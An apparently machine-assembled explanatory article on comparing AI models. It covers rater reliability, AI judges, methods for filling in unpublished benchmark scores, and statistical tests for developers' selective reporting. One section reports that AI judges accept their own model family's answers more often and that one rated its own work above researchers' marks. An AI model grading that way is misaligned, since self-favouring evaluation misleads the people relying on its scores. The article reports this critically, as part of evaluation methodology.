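Extra time and tools help only if raters use them for checks that can expose the mistakes. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run any test they liked, but the trained model's wrong programs often passed their tests. Each problem in the benchmark already had an average of 34 tests, written by people who had no time limit. With those tests, the raters would have caught mistakes that their own simple tests missed. Similarly, a hospital could give clinicians who rate an AI system the full patient record and a drug-interaction checker.

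Raters guess less when they can abstain. In the German study, the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Leaving these answers out would inflate the score of a model that does worse on hard questions, so the hospital should pass them to another expert. Philipp and colleagues brought in their tenth physician for answers on which the first two had not reached a majority. Of the 19,000 answers, 374 (2.0%) still had no consensus, too few to change overall accuracy by more than about two points.

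Abstaining depends on raters recognizing what they don't know. In the reading experiment, training led raters to accept more wrong answers with 100% confidence, and those raters would have had no reason to abstain.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating raters' reliability without an answer key. It gives each rater their own acceptance rates, s and f. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each answer as correct and estimates the rates from those verdicts. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. It keeps re-estimating the rates and the probabilities in turn until they stop changing.

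Suppose 60% of answers are right. Rater 1 accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while raters 2 and 3 each accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Rater 1 rejects an answer and the other two accept it. The odds that it is right are:

(0.60/0.40) × (0.05/0.90) × (0.80/0.60)² = 0.15

The probability that the answer is right is therefore about 13%, even though two of the three raters accepted it. Rater 1 rarely rejects a right answer, and the other two accept many wrong ones.

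The basic method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once we know whether the answer is right. This assumption fails when raters share the same gaps in knowledge. If one specialist spots dangerous interactions that ten colleagues miss, the software may give the specialist less weight for disagreeing with the rest. Adding some questions with known answers can correct this, provided they include the kinds of mistake that most raters miss. The method also treats each rater's f as the same for every model. To let it differ, the hospital would have to estimate separate rates for A and B.

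### AI judges as substitutes

AI judges can grade far more answers than physicians can. Philipp and colleagues had nine models grade the same answers as their physicians, using the same criteria. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus 87.8% of the time, and the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, agreed 69.2% of the time. A typical physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine 88.3% of the time.

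Combining AI judges didn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. The researchers searched for the best group of up to seven judges and found a group of five with a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even this tiny gain may be due to chance, because they chose and scored the group on the same questions.

The AI judges also rarely expressed uncertainty. Seven of the nine abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained. A hospital therefore can't count on them to flag the cases that need a physician.

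Favoritism is a more serious problem for comparing models. Five of the judges also graded their own answers, and four accepted them more often than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own answers less often, by 4.4 points. Some of the difference may come from general leniency, because a judge that accepts more answers from every model would also appear to favor its own.

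In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants to write feedback on 90 student answers in a programming course. Three researchers gave o1's feedback a higher average mark than the assistants' feedback. An AI judge marking the same feedback rated its own work higher than the researchers had. An AI can therefore produce better work and also overrate it, and its marks alone can't separate the two effects.

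Detailed instructions can help an AI judge agree more closely with experts. When Goldfarb and colleagues gave a judge their experts' standards, its agreement with the experts on which sources were bad reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI systems that had to invent their own standards. Part of this gap was almost inevitable because the experts' standards also defined what counted as a bad source. In addition, the company was testing its own product.

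Good instructions don't guarantee agreement, though. In Ariel and Laban's study, the outside raters' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.82 with the authors' scores but only 0.49 with two AI judges' average scores.

If the hospital uses an AI judge, the judge should come from neither Model A's family nor Model B's. That removes the most obvious source of favoritism, but the judge may still be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, as both of Fiedler's judges were in biology. Physicians should therefore check a random sample of each model's answers. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers from one model at nearly the same rate, the hospital should rely on the physicians' count for that model.

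## Estimating missing scores from the ones that were published

The buyer has now checked the 13 published scores for Models A and B, but A still has no scores on benchmarks 6, 7 and 8. If running those benchmarks isn't practical, the buyer can estimate the scores. The methods all rely on the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but they differ in how far they allow for exceptions.

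### Adding A's lead to B's scores

The simplest method takes A's average lead on the five shared benchmarks, 2.2 points, and adds it to B's other scores.

| Benchmark | Model B | Estimate for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52 | 54.2 |
| 7 | 48 | 50.2 |
| 8 | 45 | 47.2 |
| Average of benchmarks 6 to 8 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Average of all eight | 63.0 | 65.2 |

The estimates make the two overall averages comparable, but they add no evidence that A is better, because the 2.2-point lead was an assumption of the method.

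This is an additive model, in which each score is a number for the AI model plus a number for the benchmark, so A's lead over B must be the same on every benchmark. The shared benchmarks fit this well, since A leads by 2 or 3 points on each. But B scored at least 64 on all five of them and at most 52 on the other three, so we can't tell from the shared benchmarks whether A keeps its lead on harder tests. The method also assumes that A's developer didn't leave out the three scores because they were low.

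Adding points can produce estimates above 100%. If B had scored 99% on a benchmark, the estimate for A would be 101.2%. Analysts avoid this by working with the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 4.60 at 99%. A's average lead on the shared benchmarks is 0.116 in log-odds. Adding that to the log-odds of B's 99% gives an estimate of 99.1% for A. For benchmarks 6 to 8, this method gives 54.9%, 50.9% and 47.9%, each less than a point above the estimate from adding points, because the choice of scale matters little near 50%.

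### One capability number for each model

With more models in the table, the buyer doesn't have to rely on a comparison with B alone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put all models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

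C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty.

Imagine two benchmarks that both have a slope of 2, one with difficulty 1 and the other with difficulty 2.5. Model X has a capability of 1.5 and a published score only on the easier benchmark. Model Y has a capability of 2 and a published score only on the harder one.

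| | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X (capability 1.5) | 73% (published) | 12% (predicted) |
| Model Y (capability 2) | 88% (predicted) | 27% (published) |

X's published score comes from σ(2 × 0.5) and Y's from σ(2 × −0.5). Anyone comparing 73% with 27% would pick the weaker model.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Their software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and published scores, with a mild penalty on large values. As with leaderboard votes, this works only if enough shared results link the models.

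Like leaderboard ratings, the scale needs a fixed point. It also needs a fixed unit, because doubling all the slopes while halving the capabilities and difficulties wouldn't change any prediction. The researchers fixed both by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65.

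Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with newer data and rescaled numbers. To estimate a missing score, a reader needs the benchmark's difficulty and slope as well as the model's index value, all on the same scale.

The formula fits popular benchmarks fairly well. On average, it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These percentages probably overstate how well it would predict new scores, because they seem to come from the same scores used to fit it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower.

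When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the curve is almost flat and a wide range of difficulties fits the results. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, which would make the predicted scores of stronger, untested models too low.

As long as the slopes are positive, the model with the higher estimated capability gets the higher predicted score on every benchmark. If that model is A, the formula can't predict that A will score below B on benchmark 7, however likely that is, even though this is the buyer's main worry.

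### How BenchPress allows for different strengths

BenchPress, the tool built by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, lets models have different strengths. It predicts an empty cell in five steps:

1. It converts percentage scores to log-odds. Other scores, such as Codeforces ratings in competitive programming, stay as they are.
2. It standardizes each benchmark by subtracting the average of the published scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average tested model.
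3. It makes a first estimate by adding an offset for the model and an offset for the benchmark to the overall average.
4. It adds a correction based on two further factors. Each model has two numbers and so does each benchmark. The correction is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second.
5. It reverses the first two steps to get an ordinary score.

After standardization, every benchmark has an average of zero, so the first estimate of a missing score is the model's average standardized score. Suppose that average is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the benchmark with the missing score has an average log-odds of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The first estimate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 in log-odds, or a score of 71.5%. If the model's two factor numbers are 0.6 and −0.2 and the benchmark's are −0.4 and 0.3, the correction is 0.6 × (−0.4) + (−0.2)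 × 0.3 = −0.30. This lowers the standardized estimate from 0.9 to 0.6 and the predicted score to 66.4%.

The software chooses the factor numbers that best fit the published scores, again with a penalty on large values. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it finds the best ones for the models, then holds the models' numbers fixed while it finds the best ones for the benchmarks, and repeats. Because the result depends on the starting point, the software averages several runs from random starting points.

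The researchers chose two factors because using more made predictions of hidden scores worse. Two factors also accounted for over 90% of the variation between models in blocks of the table with no empty cells. This second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the block with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models, and five factors are always enough to account for all the differences between six models.

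Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the strongest pattern in the completed table was general capability. The second strongest separated benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web search and competition mathematics.

### How accurate the predictions are

To test BenchPress, the researchers hid known scores and compared its predictions with the real values. The results need careful reading because, in some tests, the researchers also counted the scores they had given the software, each with an error of zero.

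| Scores BenchPress could see for the model | Median error | Do revealed scores count as zero error? |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | 4.6 points | No |
| Up to five benchmarks chosen from the full list | 3.93 points | Yes |
| Up to five benchmarks chosen from a cheaper list | 4.55 points | Yes |
| One score, newly released models | 9.20 points | Yes |
| Five scores, newly released models | 4.83 points | Yes |
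| Ten scores, newly released models | 2.57 points | Yes |

The last three rows come from the most realistic test, which covered 27 models with more than 20 published scores each. For each model, BenchPress learned only from models released earlier. The median errors in these rows count each revealed score as an error of zero, so they understate the typical error on a hidden score. If a model has 25 published scores and ten are revealed, the median is the 13th smallest error overall but only the third smallest of the 15 errors on hidden scores. With five revealed, it is the eighth smallest of 20. Part of the improvement from 4.83 to 2.57 therefore comes from counting more zeros.

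The 3.93-point error may also be too low for new models, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks that worked best on this table and then measured the error on the same table. The median error of 4.6 points is the safest general guide to accuracy, but half of the errors are larger. The researchers reported medians because a few very large errors would have dominated the average.

BenchPress is better at predicting which of two models scores higher on a benchmark. It ordered 92.1% of pairs correctly when the true scores were at least five points apart, 88.0% when they were at least two points apart, and 83.8% across all pairs without a tie. The 88.0% includes pairs 20 or 30 points apart, so accuracy must be lower for models as close as A and B.

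If errors of this size follow a bell curve, a median of 4.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.8. Three independent errors would then give A's eight-benchmark average a standard deviation of √3 × 6.8/8, or 1.5 points. A's overall lead would be 2.2 points with a 95% margin of ±2.9. If the three errors were all the same, because the software had estimated A's general level too high or too low, the margin would be ±5.0. Both margins are larger than the lead, so the estimates can't show that A is better, even if nobody withheld anything and the published scores are exact.

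A buyer could also ask a chatbot to guess the missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had GPT-5.5 estimate each hidden score from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 without them. With the names, it may have been recalling published scores, which would not help with an unpublished one.

### Why the tests may not apply to withheld scores

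Researchers can check a predicted score only if someone has published the actual one. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tests another prediction method on the BenchPress data, notes that there is no ground truth for the naturally missing scores. The error rates above therefore measure only how accurately the methods predict published scores.

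Suppose a developer runs 30 benchmarks and withholds the ten results that fall furthest below what the others would suggest. An analyst who tests a prediction method by hiding some of the 20 published scores may predict them to within four points and conclude that the method works. But its predictions for the ten withheld scores could all be ten points too high. Withholding these results also raises the model's average, which BenchPress uses as its first estimate, so the predictions would be too high even if no withheld score fell far below its prediction.

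BenchPress gives each prediction a risk rating, based on how much different methods disagree and how much similar data is available. Among the 20% of predictions it rated safest, the median error was only 1.83 points. BenchPress does best when the benchmark has many published scores and closely resembles another benchmark, and when the same is true of the model. But the researchers trained the ratings on published scores too, so a safe rating is not evidence that a developer published its bad results.

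Ranking models without filling in missing scores has the same weakness. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) uses the results on each test item to rank the models tested on it, then combines these rankings with a formula related to the one behind Chatbot Arena. The combined rankings stayed close to those from average scores with up to 95% of the results missing. The researchers checked this on leaderboards where they had the average scores, but the check doesn't show what happens when developers choose which results to leave out. The method also needs results for each item, which developers often don't publish.

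### Models unlike earlier ones

Predictions also become less reliable when a new model differs from those in the data. The clearest evidence comes from *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. It studied a related task, estimating a model's score on one benchmark using only a few of the items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes that task from filling in a model's missing benchmark scores.

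Each method had complete results for some models but results on no more than 50 items for the models it had to predict. When the models were split at random into these two groups, most methods beat the plain average of 50 random items. One simple method did better than most. It also used 50 random items, but it learned from the other models' results how scores on those items relate to scores on the whole benchmark, which cut the average error by 37%.

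The researchers then had the methods predict the strongest models' scores after learning only from weaker models. Most no longer did better than the plain average. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a new model, because a new release is often stronger than everything before it. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found much the same on seven other datasets, where the plain average of a random tenth of the items beat every method except one, and that method was not clearly better than the average.

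The exception in both papers, called augmented inverse propensity weighting, keeps the plain average and corrects it. For example, suppose a tester runs 50 of a benchmark's 500 items and the model gets 60% of them right. A formula based on other models' results predicts an average of 58% on the tested items and 54% on the rest, which suggests that the tester happened to draw easy ones. The estimate is the plain average plus the predicted difference, multiplied by the share of items not tested:

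60% + 0.9 × (54% − 58%) = 56.4%

If the other models are a poor guide, the tested items still limit the error in the estimate. But the gains over the plain average were modest, and they shrank as new models moved further beyond the old ones.

These results don't automatically apply to BenchPress, which predicts whole benchmarks, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern. Their predictions got worse when they removed the models most similar to the target, and they predicted new models' scores less accurately from the oldest third of the table than from the middle third. If Model A uses a new training method or leads the field by a wide margin, the buyer should trust its estimated scores less.

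### What a single number leaves out

Even familiar models can have strengths that one capability number doesn't capture. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks. A good description of the results combined one general ability with a separate ability for each benchmark. In this description, the chance of a right answer is:

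σ(a<sub>0</sub>g + a<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub> − b)

Here g is the model's general ability, s<sub>k</sub> is its special ability on benchmark k, b is the item's difficulty, and the two a's are weights. If both weights are 1 and the difficulty is 0, a model with g = 1 and no special ability has a 73% chance of answering an item correctly, and so does a model with g = 0 and a special ability of 1. On a second benchmark where neither has any special ability, the first model still has a 73% chance, but the second has only 50%. A reader who saw only their equal scores on the first benchmark would expect equal scores on the second.

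Scores on other benchmarks can't predict the special ability, because the description treats it as unrelated to everything else. More published scores on those benchmarks would help estimate g but not s<sub>k</sub>.

Some training methods seem to raise some of these abilities and lower others. Models tuned to follow instructions had much higher special ability on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and lower special ability on MuSR, which tests a looser kind of reasoning. The IFEval result was stable across repeated analyses, but the MuSR result was much less stable. A one-number method would predict that a model's scores on both benchmarks rise together.

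The researchers also ranked the models by general ability after adjusting for size, training type and contributor. The new ranking was broadly similar to the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%. Top models often have close scores, so even small adjustments can reorder them, and this adjustment changed several things at once. The figures may also differ for commercial models, because the leaderboard covers open models, many of them variants of the same few originals. Still, the result gives buyers choosing among the top models a reason to check scores on relevant benchmarks as well as an overall index.

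### Choosing the next benchmark to run

If the buyer can afford to run only one or two benchmarks, prediction methods can help choose them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos select benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one that lets BenchPress best predict the rest of the table. The first five choices from the full list were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. From a list of cheaper benchmarks, they were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. They warn that these sets suit their May 2026 data and that anyone with a different table should repeat the search.

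*Submodular Benchmark Selection*, first released in May 2026 and since revised, recommends selecting benchmarks with a rule called facility location. Each benchmark's coverage is its correlation with the most similar selected benchmark, so a selected benchmark has a coverage of 1. At each step, the rule adds the benchmark that raises total coverage most.

Suppose the buyer can leave benchmarks 1 to 5 out of the calculation because their scores are of so little use in predicting scores on benchmarks 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 0.9 between benchmarks 6 and 7, 0.5 between 6 and 8, and 0.4 between 7 and 8.

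| Candidate | Total coverage if chosen first | Gain if added after benchmark 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 6 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 2.4 | already chosen |
| Benchmark 7 | 0.9 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Benchmark 8 | 0.5 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.9 | 0.5 |

The rule picks benchmark 6, then benchmark 8. Benchmark 7 looked almost as good as 6 at first, but running it adds little once 6 is in the set.

An earlier version of the paper recommended a rule based on mutual information, a measure of how much the selected scores reveal about the others. The current version withdraws that advice because the comparison behind it depended on how rounding errors broke a tie. In new tests on 11 tables of scores, facility location did significantly better than the mutual information rule in 15 of 32 comparisons and never did significantly worse. It did significantly better than random selection in 16 of 32.

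How much it helps to choose tests carefully depends on the table of scores. On 57 subject tests from the MMLU benchmark, with results for over 5,000 models, five subjects chosen by the rule explained 92% of the variation in the other scores, while five random subjects explained 89%. Accounting for the length of each subject test made a bigger difference. When only 1% of the questions could be used, a version of the rule that considered length explained 84% of the variation, compared with 37% for one that ignored it.

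On an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no rule for choosing benchmarks did significantly better than choosing at random. One rule, similar to the method Zeng and Papailiopoulos used, chose five benchmarks that should have explained 76% of the variation in the other scores, based on the estimated correlations. But on held-out models, its predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

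This seems to contradict Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose chosen sets clearly beat random ones, probably partly because they picked and tested their sets on the same models. The two papers also used different prediction methods and measures of error, and squared errors give large misses much more weight than medians do. The five recommended benchmarks are a sensible starting point for a buyer, but until somebody tests them on models that weren't used to choose them, a buyer shouldn't expect an error of 3.93 points.

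### When to run the test anyway

Benchmark 7 should stay at the top of the buyer's list, even though the selection rule ranks it last because benchmark 6 predicts it so well. A's developer is more likely to have withheld this score than any other. If the developer withheld it for being unusually bad, a prediction from benchmark 6 would fill the gap with an ordinary score, however strongly the two benchmarks correlate across other models.

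An estimate also can't replace a test when the decision depends on a small difference or a fixed minimum. If a hospital requires 85% and BenchPress predicts 87%, a typical error of 4.6 points means the real score could be above or below the minimum. But a prediction of 40% may be enough to rule out a model without paying for the test.

Some requirements aren't closely related to any published benchmark. In one experiment in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, a set of benchmarks chosen without considering a particular group predicted scores on that group no better than a random set did. A hospital that wants an AI system to summarize patient notes can't assume that benchmarks chosen to predict mathematics and coding scores will also predict how well it does this.

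Even an exact prediction would give only the total score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can also show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the questions in training. Two models that score 90% on a medical benchmark may miss different questions, and a hospital would need to know which one gets drug doses wrong.

Any estimates the buyer uses should stay in a separate column of the inventory, with the method and its usual error beside them. If they are mixed in with the published scores, someone may later mistake them for test results or use them to predict more scores.

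## Testing for selective reporting and limiting what it can hide

The estimates for benchmarks 6, 7 and 8 put Model A's overall average at 65.2, against 63 for Model B. They rest on the assumption that A's developer didn't leave those scores out because they were low, which no one can check from the published scores. A would be 2.1 points ahead of B overall if it scored 54, 50 and 47 on the three benchmarks, but 5.5 points behind if it scored 35, 30 and 25. If the developer publishes only the other five scores, the buyer sees the same table in both cases.

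*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes the same problem with customer ratings. A company sees ratings only from customers who choose to respond. If that choice depends on the rating, the company generally can't determine the true average from the ratings it has. The paper uses partial identification, which means finding every value of the average that is consistent with the data. The buyer can start with that range and then see how much each extra assumption narrows it.

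### Bounds on A's average

A's five published scores add up to 370. Its average over all eight benchmarks would be 370/8, or 46.25, if it scored 0 on the three missing ones, and 670/8, or 83.75, if it scored 100 on each. B's average of 63 is well inside that range, so without further assumptions either model could be ahead. The range is 37.5 points wide because three-eighths of A's scores are missing and each could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

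*What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) credits this kind of worst-case bound to the economist Charles Manski and uses it to compare systems that rank items for users. The bound is more informative when few results are missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well language models predict the answers of 430 people when given different information about them. Some predictions were missing or invalid, so the researchers gave each of these the smallest possible error, 0, and then the largest, 1. In 256 of 270 comparisons, the same side came out ahead whatever the missing values were. In one comparison for a Mistral model, the difference in error was between 0.0083 and 0.0191, a range so narrow that it implies only about 1% of the predictions were missing. When the researchers also allowed for chance in who took part, only 102 comparisons had a clear winner.

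With three of eight scores missing, the buyer needs assumptions to get a useful range:

| Assumption about A's missing scores | A's overall average |
|---|---|
| None | 46.25 to 83.75 |
| None is above 66, A's lowest published score | 46.25 to 71.0 |
| Benchmarks 6 and 8 match the additive prediction, and 7 could be anything | 58.9 to 71.4 |
| Each is within 8 points of the additive prediction | 62.2 to 68.2 |
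| Each is within 4 points of the additive prediction | 63.7 to 66.7 |

Only the last row puts A ahead of B for certain.

### How bad the missing scores would have to be

It is often easier to calculate how low the missing scores would have to be to change the decision. A ties with B if its eight scores add up to 504. Its five published scores add up to 370, so the missing three must add up to 134, an average of 44.7. A falls behind only if they average less than that, which is 3.7 points below B's average on the same benchmarks and 5.9 below the additive prediction. This is a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how strong an unobserved bias must be to overturn a conclusion.

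The buyer can then judge whether a 5.9-point shortfall is believable by comparing it with ordinary prediction errors. For BenchPress, the tool built by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, these errors have a standard deviation of roughly 6.8 points. If three errors were independent, their average would be 5.9 points or more below zero about 7% of the time. If all three were the same, this would happen about 19% of the time. So A could plausibly be behind even if its developer hid nothing. Deliberate withholding would make a shortfall more likely, but the buyer can't tell from these errors how much more likely, because the researchers measured them on published scores.

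The buyer's inventory gives likely reasons for the gaps. Benchmark 6 came out after Model A, and benchmark 8 is expensive, so the buyer might accept the additive predictions for both. In that case, A falls behind only if it scored below 32.6 on benchmark 7, where the prediction is 50.2. That shortfall of 17.6 points is about 2.6 standard deviations. If prediction errors followed a bell curve, one that large would occur about once in 200 predictions, but real errors include more large misses than that.

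Successive versions of a model can differ by even more on one test. OpenAI's MRCR v2 asks a model to find particular passages among many similar ones in a very long text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% on texts of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 59.2%. On texts of a million tokens, the score fell from 78.3% to 32.2%, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. Between the same two models, the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that the older model had relied on a very large reasoning budget, which the newer one doesn't support.

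That drop attracted attention because it was unusual, so it shows that a 17.6-point miss can happen but not how often. The buyer has more direct evidence in the benchmark 7 score that A's developer published for its previous model. If that model scored 46, A would have to score more than 13 points lower to fall behind B. The buyer could ask whether anything about A, such as a smaller reasoning budget, would explain such a fall.

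### Heckman's two equations

In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a method that tries to estimate the effect of selection from the data. It uses one equation for whether a value appears and another for what the value is. Applied to benchmarks, these are:

The score is published if w·γ + u > 0

Score = f(x) + ε

In the first equation, w is a list of recorded features, such as a benchmark's popularity, and γ gives the weight of each. The term u covers everything else that affects the decision, including what the developer thinks of the result. In the second equation, f(x) is the score that the recorded features predict, and ε is how far the actual score is above or below it.

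The correlation between u and ε, written ρ, measures selective reporting. If ρ is 0, the recorded features account for any pattern in the gaps. If it is positive, developers tend to publish scores that are better than expected. When u and ε follow bell curves and ε has standard deviation σ, the average published score is:

f(x) + ρσλ, where λ = φ(w·γ)/Φ(w·γ)

Here Φ(w·γ) is the probability that the developer publishes the score, and φ(w·γ) is the height of the bell curve at the same point. λ increases as publication becomes less likely.

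A's developer published five of eight scores, or 62.5%, which makes λ about 0.61. By the same reasoning, missing scores fall below f(x) by 1.01ρσ on average. With σ at 6.8 points and ρ at 0.5, published scores would be 2.1 points too high and missing ones 3.4 points too low, a gap of 5.5 points. The gap would reach the break-even value of 5.9 points at a ρ of about 0.53. If the buyer knew that ρ was usually near 0.2, A's lead would look fairly safe, but with ρ at 0.8 the lead would probably disappear.

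### Why the method needs an instrument

Heckman's two-step procedure first estimates each score's chance of publication, using both the filled and the empty cells. It then calculates λ for each published score and adds it to the formula that predicts scores. The weight on λ estimates ρσ.

But λ is computed from recorded features that usually also predict performance. If developers tend to skip hard benchmarks, for example, difficulty affects both λ and the score. The software can then separate the two effects only by relying on the assumed exact shape of the bell curve.

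An "instrument", something that affects whether a score appears but not the score itself, solves this problem. Suppose some conferences allow short papers and others long ones, and equally good methods go to both. Authors with less space publish fewer results. If the results in the short papers average 3 points higher, authors must be dropping their lower scores, and the size of the difference helps us estimate how selective they are.

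*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Gunner Levi Howe, measured how much an instrument matters. In simulations with a ρ of 0.9, Howe checked how often 90% intervals contained the right value in regions where selection had removed most of the data. Intervals from an ordinary set of neural networks did so 64.4% of the time. Heckman's two-step method reached 88.9% with an instrument but only 40.3% without one. Another way of fitting the equations reached 84.7% without an instrument, but only because its intervals were very wide. Its predictions were badly biased, and it estimated ρ at 0.14 instead of 0.9.

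Howe then tried the method, without an instrument, on real benchmark scores from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from research papers until 2025. For each task, such as image recognition or machine translation, he took the eight most-reported datasets and estimated whether papers had published unusually good scores. In 8 of 13 fits, ρ ended up at exactly 1 or −1, the limits of its range. That would mean the unexplained part of a score was perfectly correlated with the unexplained part of the decision to publish it, which is hard to believe in practice.

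The remaining fits differed in direction. A ρ of 0.87 for one pair of image datasets suggests that authors published better-than-expected results, while −0.90 for machine translation suggests the opposite. Howe presents the exercise as a warning and gives no estimate of selective reporting. He suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Release dates may not qualify, because newer benchmarks are often harder, so the date could also affect the score.

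### Why weighting fails too

Another common correction gives more weight to the kinds of score that developers publish less often. If developers publish a third of their results on hard benchmarks and all of their results on easy ones, an analyst counts each published result from a hard benchmark three times. This works when the published results from hard benchmarks are typical of the unpublished ones.

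Reweighting published scores to make up for missing ones fails when developers choose which scores on hard benchmarks to publish. Suppose ten models take a hard benchmark, and five score 50 while five score 30, for a true average of 40. Developers publish four of the 50s and one of the 30s, which average 46. Because half the results are missing, the analyst counts each published one twice, and the average is still 46.

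Better information about the benchmarks or models wouldn't help unless it explained which low scores went missing. In Howe's simulations, the weighting method used the exact probability of publication given the recorded features, which no real analyst would have. The method's intervals still contained the right value only 43.1% of the time, less often than with no correction. It gave the most weight to the results that selection had distorted most.

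### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

A different approach uses independent scores to check whether models do better on the benchmarks that developers tend to report. Ho and colleagues tried this with their capability scale. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight laboratories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, had publicly reported its own model's score on it. By that definition, SWE-bench Verified was optimized-for, while GeoBench and the game-based benchmark Balrog were not.

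The benchmarks that no laboratory reported tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. From these they took nine optimized-for benchmarks and the ten others with scores for the most models, and estimated every model's capability from each group separately. One benchmark had to appear in both groups to give the two scales a common reference point, and the researchers repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

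Models averaged 0.12 capability units higher on the optimized-for group. The researchers describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, though at their rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they randomly split the benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-value (the chance that a random split produces a gap at least that large) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across shared benchmarks and averaged 0.22. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence that laboratories optimize for benchmarks or report them strategically.

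With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A gap of 0.12 units may also be large enough to matter. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, like the invented ones in the earlier example, that gap changes a score near 50% by about 6 percentage points, slightly more than the shortfall that would put A behind B.

The definition is a bigger problem for the buyer, because a benchmark counts as "optimized-for" for every laboratory if any one of them has reported it. Suppose seven laboratories withheld poor scores on a benchmark and an eighth published a good one. If outsiders later tested all eight models, the seven poor scores would lower the optimized-for average and hide the pattern the test is meant to detect. If nobody tested them, the seven scores would be missing from the data.

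This could affect many benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in 2025 release announcements, 38.5% appeared in only one release and 63.2% in only one developer's announcements. Wang and colleagues audited only benchmarks that at least two of five release reports included. This rule excludes benchmarks that only one report included, but it doesn't show which developer left a benchmark out.

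A more direct test would classify the benchmarks separately for each model, by whether its developer reported a score. For Model A, it would compare independent scores on the reported and skipped benchmarks, after adjusting for difficulty. This requires independent scores on the skipped benchmarks, which the buyer doesn't have for A.

Other checks are easier to run but answer narrower questions. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,122 cases of AI methods proposed as replacements for existing ones and tested whether authors were more likely to report computing costs when the AI method performed better. It found no sign of this (p = 0.814). But if authors left out embarrassing costs regardless of how well their methods performed, the test couldn't detect it.

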